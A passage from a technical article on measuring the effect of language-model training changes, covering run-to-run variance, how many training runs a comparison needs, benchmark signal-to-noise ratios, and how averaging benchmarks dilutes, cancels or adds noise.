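Developers can make a similar mistake without training anything. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best on a small set of questions. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. *PACE* (2026) tests rules for deciding which changes self-modifying agents should keep. When agents kept every change that scored better, they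 accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run. According to a check at temperature 0, 72% to 100% of these were false improvements.

These errors come from the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, so larger tests and repeated scoring reduce them. Neither remedy would have helped in the case of the renamed variable if the two trained models really differed in quality, because only more training runs can show that such a difference comes from the seed.

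### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains each of two recipes *n* times and compares the mean scores. If the run-to-run standard deviation is σ for both, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/*n*). In a test at the 5% level, the team concludes that the recipes differ when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that conclusion 90% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be a further 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold. So Δ must be at least (1.96 + 1.28) × σ√(2/*n*), and solving for *n* gives the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use:

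*n* = 2 × ((*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) × σ / Δ)²

Here *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96 and *z*<sub>β</sub> is 1.28, so *n* is about 21 × (σ/Δ)². With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 21 × (4.4/6.3)² = 10.2 runs of each recipe, which rounds up to 11. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes 39.7, which rounds up to 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

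The formula also gives the smallest true difference that a fixed number of runs would detect 90% of the time:

| Runs of each recipe | Smallest difference detected, σ = 4.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 points |
| 3 | 11.6 points |
| 5 | 9.0 points |
| 10 | 6.4 points |
| 40 | 3.2 points |

The first row assumes that the team already knows σ, because one run of each recipe gives no estimate of it. The other small numbers are somewhat optimistic too, since a team that estimates σ from a few runs needs a stricter threshold than 1.96. The number of runs needed also depends heavily on σ. Detecting 6.3 points would take 3 runs if σ were 2.3, the low end of the interval for the Greek study, and about 400 if it were 27.7, the high end.

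The suite average in the example may vary much less than the Greek scores. If its run-to-run standard deviation is 0.3 points, about a third of comparisons between two runs of the same recipe will show a rise of 0.2 points or more. With that much variation, detecting a true effect of 0.2 points would take 48 runs on the old data and 48 on the new.

Few teams have enough computing power for that many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a machine with eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors and could not do 11 runs per recipe, let alone 40. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is for developers with one or a few processors, and contrasts their budget with published work that trains a model of 32 billion weights on dozens of processors for two weeks. At that scale, 11 runs of each of two recipes, one after another, would take 44 weeks.

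A team that only has to choose between two recipes can accept weaker evidence. With σ = 4.4 and a true difference of 6.3 points, the team will pick the better recipe 84% of the time with one run of each, and 96% of the time with three runs of each. For a difference of 3.2 points, the figures are 70% and 81%. Those odds may be acceptable if both recipes cost the same and the team can easily change its mind, but they are poor support for a claim that the new data works, especially if the team tries many changes and most of them do nothing. Giving both recipes the same seeds sometimes reduces the noise in the comparison.

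### Late checkpoints as a substitute for more runs

Because retraining takes so much compute, developers look for a way to estimate the noise with less. Scores also vary across the last few checkpoints of a single run, and measuring that variation takes no extra training. Heineman and colleagues tested whether it could stand in for the variation between seeds. They pretrained 20 models of 1 billion weights with the same recipe, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders, which took 23,000 processor-hours.

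For each benchmark, they compared the variation between runs with the variation within a run. For the first, they averaged the scores of each run's late checkpoints and took the standard deviation of these averages over the ten runs. For the second, they took the standard deviation among a run's late checkpoints. Benchmarks that varied more between runs also varied more within a run. The *R*², the share of the differences between benchmarks that a straight line accounts for, was 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order. They concluded that checkpoint variation is a reasonable estimate of noise when training with more seeds would take too much compute, and they use it in their signal-to-noise ratio, which ranks benchmarks by how well they separate models.

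The correlation doesn't justify using the checkpoint figure as σ in the formula. Suppose three benchmarks have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 points among late checkpoints, and 0.6, 1.5 and 3.0 points among runs. The *R*² is 1, yet the checkpoint figures are all too small by a factor of three. Since the number of runs needed is proportional to σ², a team that used the checkpoint figures would plan for a ninth of the runs it needs. In the Greek case, it would plan for 5 runs instead of 40.

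Heineman and colleagues can be right that checkpoints show which benchmarks are noisy, even if checkpoints are a bad guide to how many seeds a comparison needs. We would also expect a high correlation between checkpoint noise and seed noise if some benchmarks have fewer questions than others, because the score on a short test moves more with any change, whether another thousand training steps or another seed.

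Scores probably vary less between the late checkpoints of one run than between separate runs, because the checkpoints share their starting values and almost all of their training history. Developers also usually make the training steps smaller towards the end, so these checkpoints have very similar weights. Separate runs share only the recipe. A finished model's score is subject to both kinds of variation, since it depends on which run produced the model and on the step at which training stopped. Even if the two kinds were equally large, using checkpoint variation alone would understate σ by a factor of √2 and the number of runs needed by half.

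Using the spread among late checkpoints as a substitute is riskier still in post-training, which the 20-model experiment didn't cover. If a model settles into answering "unknown" to most logic questions, its last few checkpoints will probably all do the same, so their scores will be steady but 8 points too low. In reinforcement learning, scores can be just as steady in a run where the model never learns a good method as in one where it does. The spread can also overstate the noise. Finetuning runs are often short, and if the score is still rising when training ends, the spread includes progress as well as noise.

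Scoring late checkpoints is still useful because it can show that a difference between two final models is too small to interpret. If the average moves by 0.5 points between consecutive late checkpoints with no upward trend, the team can tell without another run that a 0.2-point difference is too small. But even if the checkpoints agree to within 0.05 points, the team still doesn't know what score a second seed would have given.

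## How strongly a benchmark responds to a training change

More runs and larger tests reduce the noise in a score, but they reveal an effect only if the training change moves the score. The team in the example could train fifty models on each dataset and still find no difference on its programming benchmarks.

A benchmark's sensitivity to a training change is the expected change in its score. If the training change moves the probability of a right answer on item *i* from *pᵢ* to *pᵢ*′, the sensitivity is the average of *pᵢ*′ − *pᵢ* over all the items. It therefore depends on both the training change and the starting model. The same mathematics test might move by 5 points when developers add mathematics data and not at all when they add pairs about bluffing. An item that the starting model already gets right every time cannot add to a gain.

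### Why a score can stay still when a model improves

When a model scores near zero on a benchmark, it can improve without getting any more answers right. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 14 sizes on 25 text corpora to test how well small models predict which corpus is best for a larger one. On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the small models' pass rates were almost useless for this because the tasks were too hard. When the researchers instead measured how much probability the small models gave to a correct program, they could identify the better corpus in about 80% of comparisons.

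On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score a model gets by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, or 25% + 0.75*k*. Learning another 4% of the answers therefore raises the score by only 3 points, or 2 on a yes-or-no test. A model that doesn't know the answers may also favour one option, which adds noise. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, because their models usually switched between the more common answer and the less common one. If 60% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that knows no more or less than before can fall from 60% to 40% by switching from always answering "yes" to always answering "no".

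Mislabelled items further reduce a benchmark's response, because as a model improves, more of its correct answers to those items are marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the items in a yes-or-no test have the wrong answer in the key. A model whose true accuracy rises from 80% to 90% goes from 77% to 86%, a gain of 9 points instead of 10. A perfect model scores 95%, so the last 5 points are not room for improvement. Heineman and colleagues looked for a link between such errors and poor measurement in MMLU. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, 10 were also among the 20 subjects that separated models least well relative to noise. About 7 would be expected by chance, so the evidence for a link is weak.

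Models that already score near the top of a benchmark's scale have little left to gain. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest observed score. They call it stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but still have room to improve. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated.

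That count depends on an unusual standard error, which uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. A 10,000-item test then gets the standard error of a 100-item one, which is ten times too large for question-sampling noise. With the true number of items, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order of saturation (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories, so the order is better evidence than the count.

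### How many items can still move

A benchmark can stop responding to improvements long before its score reaches 100%. If a model always solves 80% of the items and never solves the rest, a modest improvement to the model may not change any answers, leaving the score at 80%.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, checked for this before studying how upgrading from one GPT model to the next changes answers to individual questions. They drew 30 random items from each of 11 benchmarks and ran each item ten times on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as informative if at least one of the three models got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. The last column of the table below gives the 95% Wilson interval for six of the benchmarks.

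| Benchmark | Subject | Informative items out of 30 | Likely share in the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH hard | Olympiad mathematics | 21 | 52% to 83% |
| IFBench | Instruction following | 17 | 39% to 73% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level knowledge | 13 | 27% to 61% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 8 | 14% to 44% |
| IFEval | Instruction following | 8 | 14% to 44% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 2 | 2% to 21% |

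Suppose a training change raises the success rate by 10 points on every informative item and has no effect on the others. In these samples, the score would rise by 5.7 points on IFBench, 2.7 on IFEval and 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. IFEval and IFBench both test instruction following, so a team that used only IFEval could miss an improvement that IFBench would show.

The count can understate how much a benchmark responds to a large change. If GPT-5.4 failed an item ten times out of ten and the two later models passed it every time, Xu and Wu would not count it as informative, even though it separates the models as clearly as any item can. Their criterion suits small changes, which mostly affect items that a model sometimes gets right. The count also applies only to models of about this strength. For a much weaker model, MMLU-Pro might have many more informative items and Omni-MATH almost none.

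### Signal, noise and their ratio

Sensitivity is hard to measure directly, because it takes many runs with the change and many without it. Heineman and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, which compares how far a benchmark spreads models apart with how much one model's score fluctuates:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over a set of models trained with similar amounts of computing power

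noise = standard deviation / mean score, over the last few checkpoints of one run

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

For example, if 25 models score between 37% and 43% with a mean of 40%, the signal is 6/40, or 0.15. If one model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.4 points around the same mean, the noise is 0.4/40, or 0.01, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 15. Dividing by the mean makes benchmarks with different scales comparable.

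HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, has little noise but also little signal, because models trained on different corpora get similar scores. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, has a lot of signal and a lot of noise. Different models' scores vary widely, but the score of a single run also varied across a range of 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. For models with 1 billion weights, the signal-to-noise ratio was 11.8 for HellaSwag and 6.6 for ARC Challenge.

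Noise alone can produce a low ratio. If 25 models were equally good and their scores varied only as much as one model's checkpoints do, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would average about 3.9 standard deviations, giving a ratio of about 3.9. With eight models, the ratio would be about 2.8.

The ratio also changes with the size of the models, as Heineman and colleagues found when they calculated it at four sizes:

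| Benchmark | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Minerva MATH 500 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

SocialIQA's noise hardly changed between the smallest and largest models, but its signal fell from 0.119 to 0.026 as scores moved closer together. On the mathematics test, the smallest models scored near the minimum. The standard deviation among checkpoints was more than half of the mean score at 1.5 billion weights and 9% of the mean at 32 billion. The models in each column came from different developers, so some of these changes may reflect which models were available at each size.

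### Whether the ratio predicts good decisions

Developers who test training changes on small models need the option that does better there to do better on large models too. Magnusson and colleagues measure this with decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of options that small and large experiments put in the same order. If small models rank three corpora A, B, C and large models rank them A, C, B, two of the three pairs agree and the decision accuracy is 67%. Guessing would give 50% on average. The researchers compared 25 corpora, which form 300 pairs. When they ranked the corpora by the average of ten benchmarks, the order from models with 150 million weights matched the order from large models on about 80% of the pairs.

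Heineman and colleagues used the same models to test their ratio. They calculated signal and noise on small models, with between 60 and 750 million weights, and compared them with each benchmark's decision accuracy for models with 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio did, with an *R*² of 0.63 (a table in their appendix gives 0.57). This makes sense because a benchmark can rank corpora reliably only if the gaps between their scores are large relative to the noise. Magnusson and colleagues had already found that MMLU ranked corpora reliably because its scores varied little from run to run, and that ARC Easy did so because its scores differed widely between corpora.

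They chose their measure of signal from more than 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, and choosing a measure this way tends to exaggerate the result. The exaggeration is probably small here, because the standard deviation between models, divided by the mean, did almost as well (0.566 against 0.569).

With an *R*² of 0.63, some benchmarks can still fall far from the trend. HellaSwag had a higher ratio than ARC Challenge at 1 billion weights, but models with 150 million weights predicted the better corpus only 74% of the time on HellaSwag, compared with 83% on ARC Challenge. One likely reason is that HellaSwag needs more training computation before it starts to respond. Magnusson and colleagues found that its decision accuracy stayed flat until computation passed a threshold and then rose steadily, while ARC Easy gave useful rankings with five orders of magnitude less computation.

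Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, points out that measures like decision accuracy count every misordered pair equally, however large the gap between the two options. If small models ranked the worst of 25 corpora first and put the other 24 in the right order, only 24 of the 300 pairs would be wrong. Decision accuracy would be 92%, but a team that picked the top-ranked corpus would get the worst one. Near-ties cause the opposite problem. The order of two almost equal corpora may be a matter of luck even at large scale, and getting it wrong does almost no harm, but it counts as much as any other error.

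### Another ratio with the same name

*Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of Portuguese language models, also rates benchmarks by a signal-to-noise ratio, but defines it as the mean score divided by the standard deviation across the checkpoints of one training run. This ratio doesn't compare models, and a benchmark can get a high value by not responding to training at all. For example, scores of 64, 66, 65, 64 and 66 at successive checkpoints give a ratio of 65, while scores of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 give about 5 because the steady progress counts as noise.

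The same thing happened with real scores. The researchers tested checkpoints of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and also calculated the rank correlation between score and training step. This correlation is 1 if the score rises from each checkpoint to the next, and about 0 if the score shows no trend.

| Benchmark | Mean / standard deviation | Correlation with training step |
|---|---|---|
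| ASSIN2 Paraphrase | 29.0 | 0.27 |
| FAQUAD NLI | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (Portuguese) | 6.9 | 0.92 |

A team that chose by this ratio alone would keep the two tests that barely tracked training and drop the one that tracked it well. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this by also using the correlation, and kept MMLU in their final suite. Readers who see a "signal-to-noise ratio" for a benchmark therefore need to check the formula. From here on, the term has the meaning Heineman and colleagues gave it.

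### A change in refusals

Suppose a team tunes a model to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. HellaSwag distinguishes pretrained models well relative to its noise, but it can't show whether this tuning worked. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed endings. The model never writes a reply, so it can't refuse.

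Tests with written answers may be no better at detecting a drop in refusals. Xu and Wu sorted all the answers in their main study by type and found no refusals among 90,000 answers to SuperGPQA and Omni-MATH questions. On IFBench, each of the three models refused between 2 and 5 times in 15,000 answers. Removing all of those refusals could raise an IFBench score by at most 0.03 points, even though more than half of the IFBench items in the screening were informative about other differences between the models. But the three benchmarks could reveal an increase in refusals, because scores on all of them would probably fall if tuning made a model refuse 3% of ordinary questions.

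The main limit on using pretraining ratios for alignment tuning is that Heineman and colleagues measured signal as the spread between base models, which have had no post-training and differ mostly in what they learned from their training text. Two versions of a chat model trained on different preference data may have the same knowledge and differ only in when they admit ignorance or decline a request. The noise also differs, because noise measured across late pretraining checkpoints doesn't include variation that arises in finetuning, such as the missing final lines in the Greek study. The ratio can even change within pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues recalculated it for the later stage of their base model's training, then dropped CRUXEval from the average because it was too noisy, though it measured something useful.

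A pretraining ratio is still useful for choosing tests of side effects. A benchmark that separates base models of the same size and strength well is a reasonable test of whether alignment tuning has damaged knowledge or reasoning. A very low ratio is also a warning if its cause, such as few items or frequent guessing, will remain after tuning.

But a low ratio is no reason to discard a test of the behaviour that the team wants to change. Base models might all bluff on nearly every question they can't answer, so their scores on an honesty benchmark might span only 3 points. If the standard deviation among checkpoints is 1 point, the ratio is 3. A knowledge test with a range of 12 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of 24. If the new preference pairs raise the honesty score by 6 points and leave the knowledge score unchanged, only the honesty benchmark shows the effect of training,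 despite its lower ratio.

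## What averaging over benchmarks does to effects and to noise

The team would notice a 6-point rise on its honesty benchmark, but it decides whether to keep the new data based on the average of ten scores. Averaging usually shrinks both the effect of a training change and the noise around it, so it helps only when the noise shrinks more than the effect.

### Dilution

If a training change raises one benchmark by *d* points and leaves the others unchanged, the average over *k* benchmarks rises by *d*/*k*. A 6-point gain on an honesty benchmark therefore adds 0.6 points to an average of ten benchmarks, but only 0.2 points if the team adds twenty knowledge tests to the suite.

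A skill's weight thus depends on how many of the suite's benchmarks test it. In the example, eight of the ten benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming, so honesty and instruction following together have a fifth of the weight. A 2026 track of the BabyLM contest, in which developers train language models on small amounts of text, has a similar imbalance. It ranks models by the mean of nine scores, seven for language tasks and two for human-like behaviour. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) writes this mean as (7*N* + 2*H*)/9, where *N* is the average of the seven language scores and *H* the average of the other two. A model that loses 1 point on *N* has to gain 3.5 points on *H* to make up for it. In September 2026, the leading model was 0.45 points ahead of the best entry from another team, a gap that a 2-point gain on *H* would close. The model with the highest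 *N* did not come first, because its human-behaviour scores were weaker.

### Cancellation

Suppose the new preference pairs raise honesty by 6 points but also make the model add caveats more often where the user asked for a fixed format, which lowers instruction following by 4. The average of the ten benchmarks rises by (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2 points. It would rise by the same amount if every benchmark gained 0.2 points. More training runs would give the team a more precise estimate of the average gain but would not help them tell these cases apart.

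If the team values a point on every benchmark equally, the new data is a small improvement. But few teams choose their benchmarks with equal weights in mind, and the weights can change for trivial reasons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks in a statistical model, notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight. The same is roughly true of a simple average. If the team splits its honesty benchmark this way, the new data raises the average of the resulting eleven scores by (6 + 6 − 4)/11, or 0.73 points. If it splits the instruction-following benchmark instead, the new data lowers the average by 0.18 points, even though the models' answers are the same.

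If a training change moved every score by the same amount, the choice of weights wouldn't affect the average change. Weights matter more when results are uneven, and *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) found this pattern within individual benchmarks. When the researchers removed items from overrepresented topics in 19 benchmarks, overall scores changed substantially where models' performance was uneven across topics, and much less where it was even.

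Offsetting differences also appear among the 57 subjects of MMLU. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers continued training a model on texts with false information, in one case about a capital city and in another about the spleen. They then compared each version with the original model:

| Points lost | False texts about a capital | False texts about the spleen |
|---|---|---|
| Global Facts | 12.0 | 2.0 |
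| Anatomy | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| College Medicine | 0.6 | 9.2 |
| Mean of the three | 7.7 | 8.9 |

The two versions differ by between 5 and 10 points in each subject, but by only 1.3 points on average. Some of the largest gaps among the 57 subjects will be partly luck, though it makes sense that false texts about an organ would do more damage in medicine. Across all subjects, the capital version scored 4.39 points below the original model, but only 0.31 points below a control model trained on truthful texts. The 95% interval for the difference from the control ran from 0.86 points below to 0.24 above, so the overall score does not clearly show that the false texts did more harm than the true ones.

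Medical researchers have long had the same problem with composite outcomes, which count a patient as affected if any of several events occurs. *Testing for heterogeneity among the components of a binary composite outcome* describes a trial of radiation treatment inside the coronary arteries. Of the treated patients, 24.4% died, had a heart attack or had a repeat procedure, compared with 42.1% of those given a placebo, a clear benefit (*p* = 0.02). But heart attacks alone were more common with the treatment, at 9.9% against 4.1%, although that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.09). *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* gives the example of a sedating drug that reduces pain and improves sleep but impairs daily functioning. The usual advice in medicine is to report each component alongside the composite.

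### The noise in an average

Random errors in different scores also partly cancel, which is the main statistical argument for averaging. If the errors are independent and benchmark *i* has standard deviation *sᵢ*, then

variance of the average = (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*<sub>k</sub>²) / *k*²

If every benchmark has the same standard deviation *s*, the average of *k* benchmarks has variance *s*²/*k* and standard deviation *s*/√*k*. For ten benchmarks, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.32*s*.

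The errors may not be independent, however. The correlation *r* between two benchmarks' errors is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if they always rise and fall together in proportion. Each pair of benchmarks adds 2*rsᵢsⱼ* to the sum in brackets. With equal standard deviations and the same correlation for all pairs, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so together they add *k*(*k* − 1)*rs*². Dividing everything by *k*² gives

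variance of the average = *s*² × (1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × *r*)

For *k* = 10 and *r* = 0.3, the expression in brackets is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Its square root is 0.61, so the noise in the average is almost twice what it would be with independent errors. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a multiple of *s*:

| Benchmarks | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
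| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

With a correlation of 0.3, ten benchmarks reduce noise about as much as three independent ones would. Adding more benchmarks never brings the standard deviation of the average below √*r* × *s*, or 0.55*s*.

How strongly errors are correlated across benchmarks depends on where they come from. Answer-sampling noise is nearly independent from one benchmark to the next because the model draws each answer separately. Question-sampling noise is too, as long as the benchmarks contain different questions. Errors from run-to-run variance can be correlated because all ten scores come from the same set of weights. If one run produces a model that often leaves out the final answer line, it will lose points on every benchmark whose scoring program looks for that line. In the Greek study by Kirouane and Petrocheilos,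 one seed lowered both logic and instruction-following scores.

Errors on different benchmarks can also be negatively correlated. A run that happens to produce a more cautious model may score higher on honesty and lower on factual questions. If so, the average will vary less than the formula for independent errors predicts. To find out which case applies, a team has to train the same recipe several times and compare scores across benchmarks.

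### Domination by the noisiest benchmark

Because the formula squares the standard deviations, a benchmark with ten times the standard deviation of another contributes a hundred times as much variance. A single noisy benchmark can therefore account for most of the noise in the average.

Wang warns that averaging MMLU with the much shorter HumanEval probably gives a worse result than using MMLU alone. For a model that scores about 50% on both, the standard error is 0.5 points on MMLU and 3.9 points on HumanEval. The standard error of the average is then √(0.5² + 3.9²)/2, or about 2 points, four times that of MMLU alone.

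The average could still be the better measure if HumanEval responded much more strongly to the training change. If MMLU rose by 1 point, HumanEval would have to rise by about 7 points for the average to show the change as clearly as MMLU alone. If the two responded equally, adding HumanEval would help only if its standard error were less than √3 (about 1.7) times MMLU's. For a suite that already has *k* equally noisy and independent benchmarks, the limit on this ratio is √(2 + 1/*k*), which falls towards 1.4 as the suite grows.

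*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measured how much scores vary when models repeat the same tests, found this kind of domination in practice. Its overall noise measure for each model depended mostly on a few highly variable model-benchmark combinations, especially those involving Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers concluded that no single noise figure could describe their suite. Ettinger and colleagues reported CRUXEval separately from their average because of the same risk of domination.

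### The ten-benchmark example in numbers

All three effects can occur together. Suppose the new preference pairs raise honesty by 6 points, lower instruction following by 4, and have no effect on the other eight benchmarks. The run-to-run standard deviation is 5 points on one of those eight, a programming test, and 0.5 points on each of the other nine benchmarks. A standard deviation of 5 points is realistic, given the 4.4 points among the three Greek runs. Suppose also that the errors are independent and other sources of noise are negligible.

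For one run, the variance of the average is (9 × 0.5² + 5²)/10², or 0.2725, so the standard deviation is 0.52 points. The programming test contributes 92% of that variance. The team compares one run on the old data with one on the new, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.74 points. The true change in the average is 0.2 points, about a quarter of that. On a single benchmark with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.71. The change in honesty is therefore 8.5 standard deviations from zero, and the change in instruction following is 5.7.

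| What the team looks at | True change | Noise in the difference | Change / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | +0.20 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| Average without the noisy programming test | +0.22 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Honesty alone | +6.0 | 0.71 | 8.5 |
| Instruction following alone | −4.0 | 0.71 | −5.7 |

The average of all ten scores would rise in 61% of such comparisons. The team's decision would be only slightly better than a coin toss, even though the new data has two large effects that are easy to see in the separate scores.

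Dropping the noisy test cuts the noise by two thirds, but the change in the average is still smaller than one standard deviation, mainly because the drop in instruction following offsets gains on other benchmarks. If instruction following had stayed the same, the average of the nine would have risen by 0.67 points, or 2.8 standard deviations, and the team would probably have noticed. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors would raise the noise in the nine-benchmark average from 0.24 to 0.43 points.

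By the formula for the number of runs, detecting the 0.2-point rise in the average 90% of the time would take about 143 runs of each recipe with all ten benchmarks, or 12 without the noisy one. The team would then know that the average had risen slightly, but not that the model had become more honest and worse at following instructions. One run of each recipe would be enough to detect either of those effects in the separate scores, if the team already knew how noisy each benchmark was.

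It would need to know this for every benchmark, because the separate scores can also mislead. On the noisy programming test, two runs will differ by 5 points or more in almost half of comparisons, even though the new data has no effect on programming. A team that looked for the largest change might therefore blame the new preference pairs for a drop in the programming score that happened by chance.

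### When averaging helps

Averaging works best when a training change has a small effect on many benchmarks. Suppose a change raises all ten scores by 0.5 points, and each score varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. In a comparison of one run with the change and one without, the expected rise is 0.7 times the standard deviation of the difference for any one benchmark, but 2.2 times for the average.

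More generally, suppose *m* of *k* benchmarks gain *d* points and the rest don't change. If the benchmarks have independent errors, each with standard deviation *s* in each run, the average rises by *md*/*k* and has a standard deviation of *s*/√*k*. Its ratio of effect to noise is then *m*/√*k* times that of one affected benchmark, so the average is more informative only when *m* is greater than √*k*. At least four benchmarks have to respond in a suite of ten, and at least six in a suite of thirty. Related tests are likely to meet this condition because they draw on the same skill. However, if a team doesn't know in advance which benchmark will respond, an average may be safer than a guess.

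Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *H-Scale*, measured how much averaging reduces answer-sampling noise. They tested ways to compress a model's weights to four bits each, scoring every version three times on a suite of five or eight benchmarks. The median standard deviation was 0.39 points for a single benchmark and 0.14 for the suite average. If errors were independent across benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.39 on each would give 0.17 for an average of five and 0.14 for an average of eight, so these results show no sign of substantial correlation. But the three repetitions used the same weights, so we can't tell from them whether errors from one training run to another would cancel as well.

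Yu and colleagues took the small variation in the averages as evidence that their method improves performance overall. In one comparison, adding it to the simplest compression method raised the average of eight benchmarks from 64.04 to 64.78, which is large relative to the measured noise. But GPQA rose by 5.17 points, which accounts for 87% of the gain. The other seven benchmarks rose by an average of 0.11 points, and three of them fell. The low noise is therefore evidence that the gain would reappear if they rescored the same models, but it doesn't show that the improvement is broad. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, recommends publishing checks for dependence on a few tasks alongside the mean. It also cautions that these checks can't distinguish whether a result depends on a few tasks or the suite's tasks are very diverse.

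Heineman and colleagues provide evidence on which benchmarks are worth averaging. They calculated decision accuracy for both single benchmarks and averages, using the ranking of 25 corpora with 60-million-weight models to predict their ranking with 1-billion-weight models. They report results for ordinary scores and for bits per byte, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the correct answer.

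| Decision accuracy | Bits per byte | Ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 95.6% | 80.0% |
| MBPP | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| Average of four programming benchmarks | 96.7% | 85.7% |
| Average of the mathematics benchmarks | 88.3% | 42.7% |
| Average of 19 knowledge benchmarks | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 68.9% | 62.2% |

On bits per byte, the programming average beat HumanEval and MBPP by only three or four of the 300 pairs of corpora, so that lead could easily be luck. The advantage was larger with ordinary scores, where the single benchmarks had more room to improve. Two of the four benchmarks in the average, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are versions of the other two with stricter checks of the answers, which limits how far the four benchmarks' errors can cancel.

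At three of the four larger model sizes that Heineman and colleagues studied, the programming average also had a better signal-to-noise ratio than any single benchmark in it. For models with 32 billion weights, the ratio was 5.6 for the average and 3.6 for the best benchmark in it.

Averaging related tests doesn't help if the training change affects none of their scores. With ordinary scores, the mathematics average did no better than guessing, because the problems were too hard for the small models.

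When scored in bits per byte, the average of all 30 benchmarks did worse than 25 of them individually. Part of the reason is probably that opposite effects cancel in the average. A corpus with more program code may raise the programming scores and lower some of the knowledge scores, which brings the corpora's averages closer together and makes it easier for noise to reverse their order. Bits per byte also has a different range on each benchmark, so the benchmarks with the widest ranges have the most influence on the average.

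Noise seems to matter too. With ordinary scores, averaging over the last five checkpoints of both the small and large models raised the decision accuracy of the 30-benchmark average from 62% to 77%. Using small models with 150 million weights instead of 60 million also raised it to 77.0% on ordinary scores, close to the programming average's 80.3%. The two averages are also not quite comparable, because each predicts its own large-model counterpart and so has a different target.

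One of the results against broad averages looks like an error. For models with 32 billion weights, the average over knowledge benchmarks had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.0, compared with 27.2 for TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. The average's noise was 5.6% of its mean, while no single knowledge benchmark in the same table had noise above 2.1%. An average of a fixed set of benchmarks can't be noisier, relative to its mean, than its noisiest member. Some checkpoints may have lacked results for some benchmarks, so that the average covered different benchmarks at different checkpoints. It is still reasonable to follow the advice of Heineman and colleagues and compare models on individual benchmarks with high signal-to-noise ratios when an average has a low one.

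Some developers of broad test suites avoid an overall average. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), which describes a suite with contributions from many research groups, averages scores only within each ability, on the grounds that the tasks are too varied for a single composite score to mean anything. The choice of summary can still matter within an ability, since a model can have a high average score in machine translation without consistently ranking near the top on the subtasks.

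## Gains and losses that cancel inside one benchmark score

A benchmark score is itself an average over items, so gains and losses can cancel inside it too. Suppose an old model solves 600 of 1,000 items and a new one solves 620. The score rises by 2 percentage points whether the new model gained 20 items and lost none or gained 120 and lost 100.

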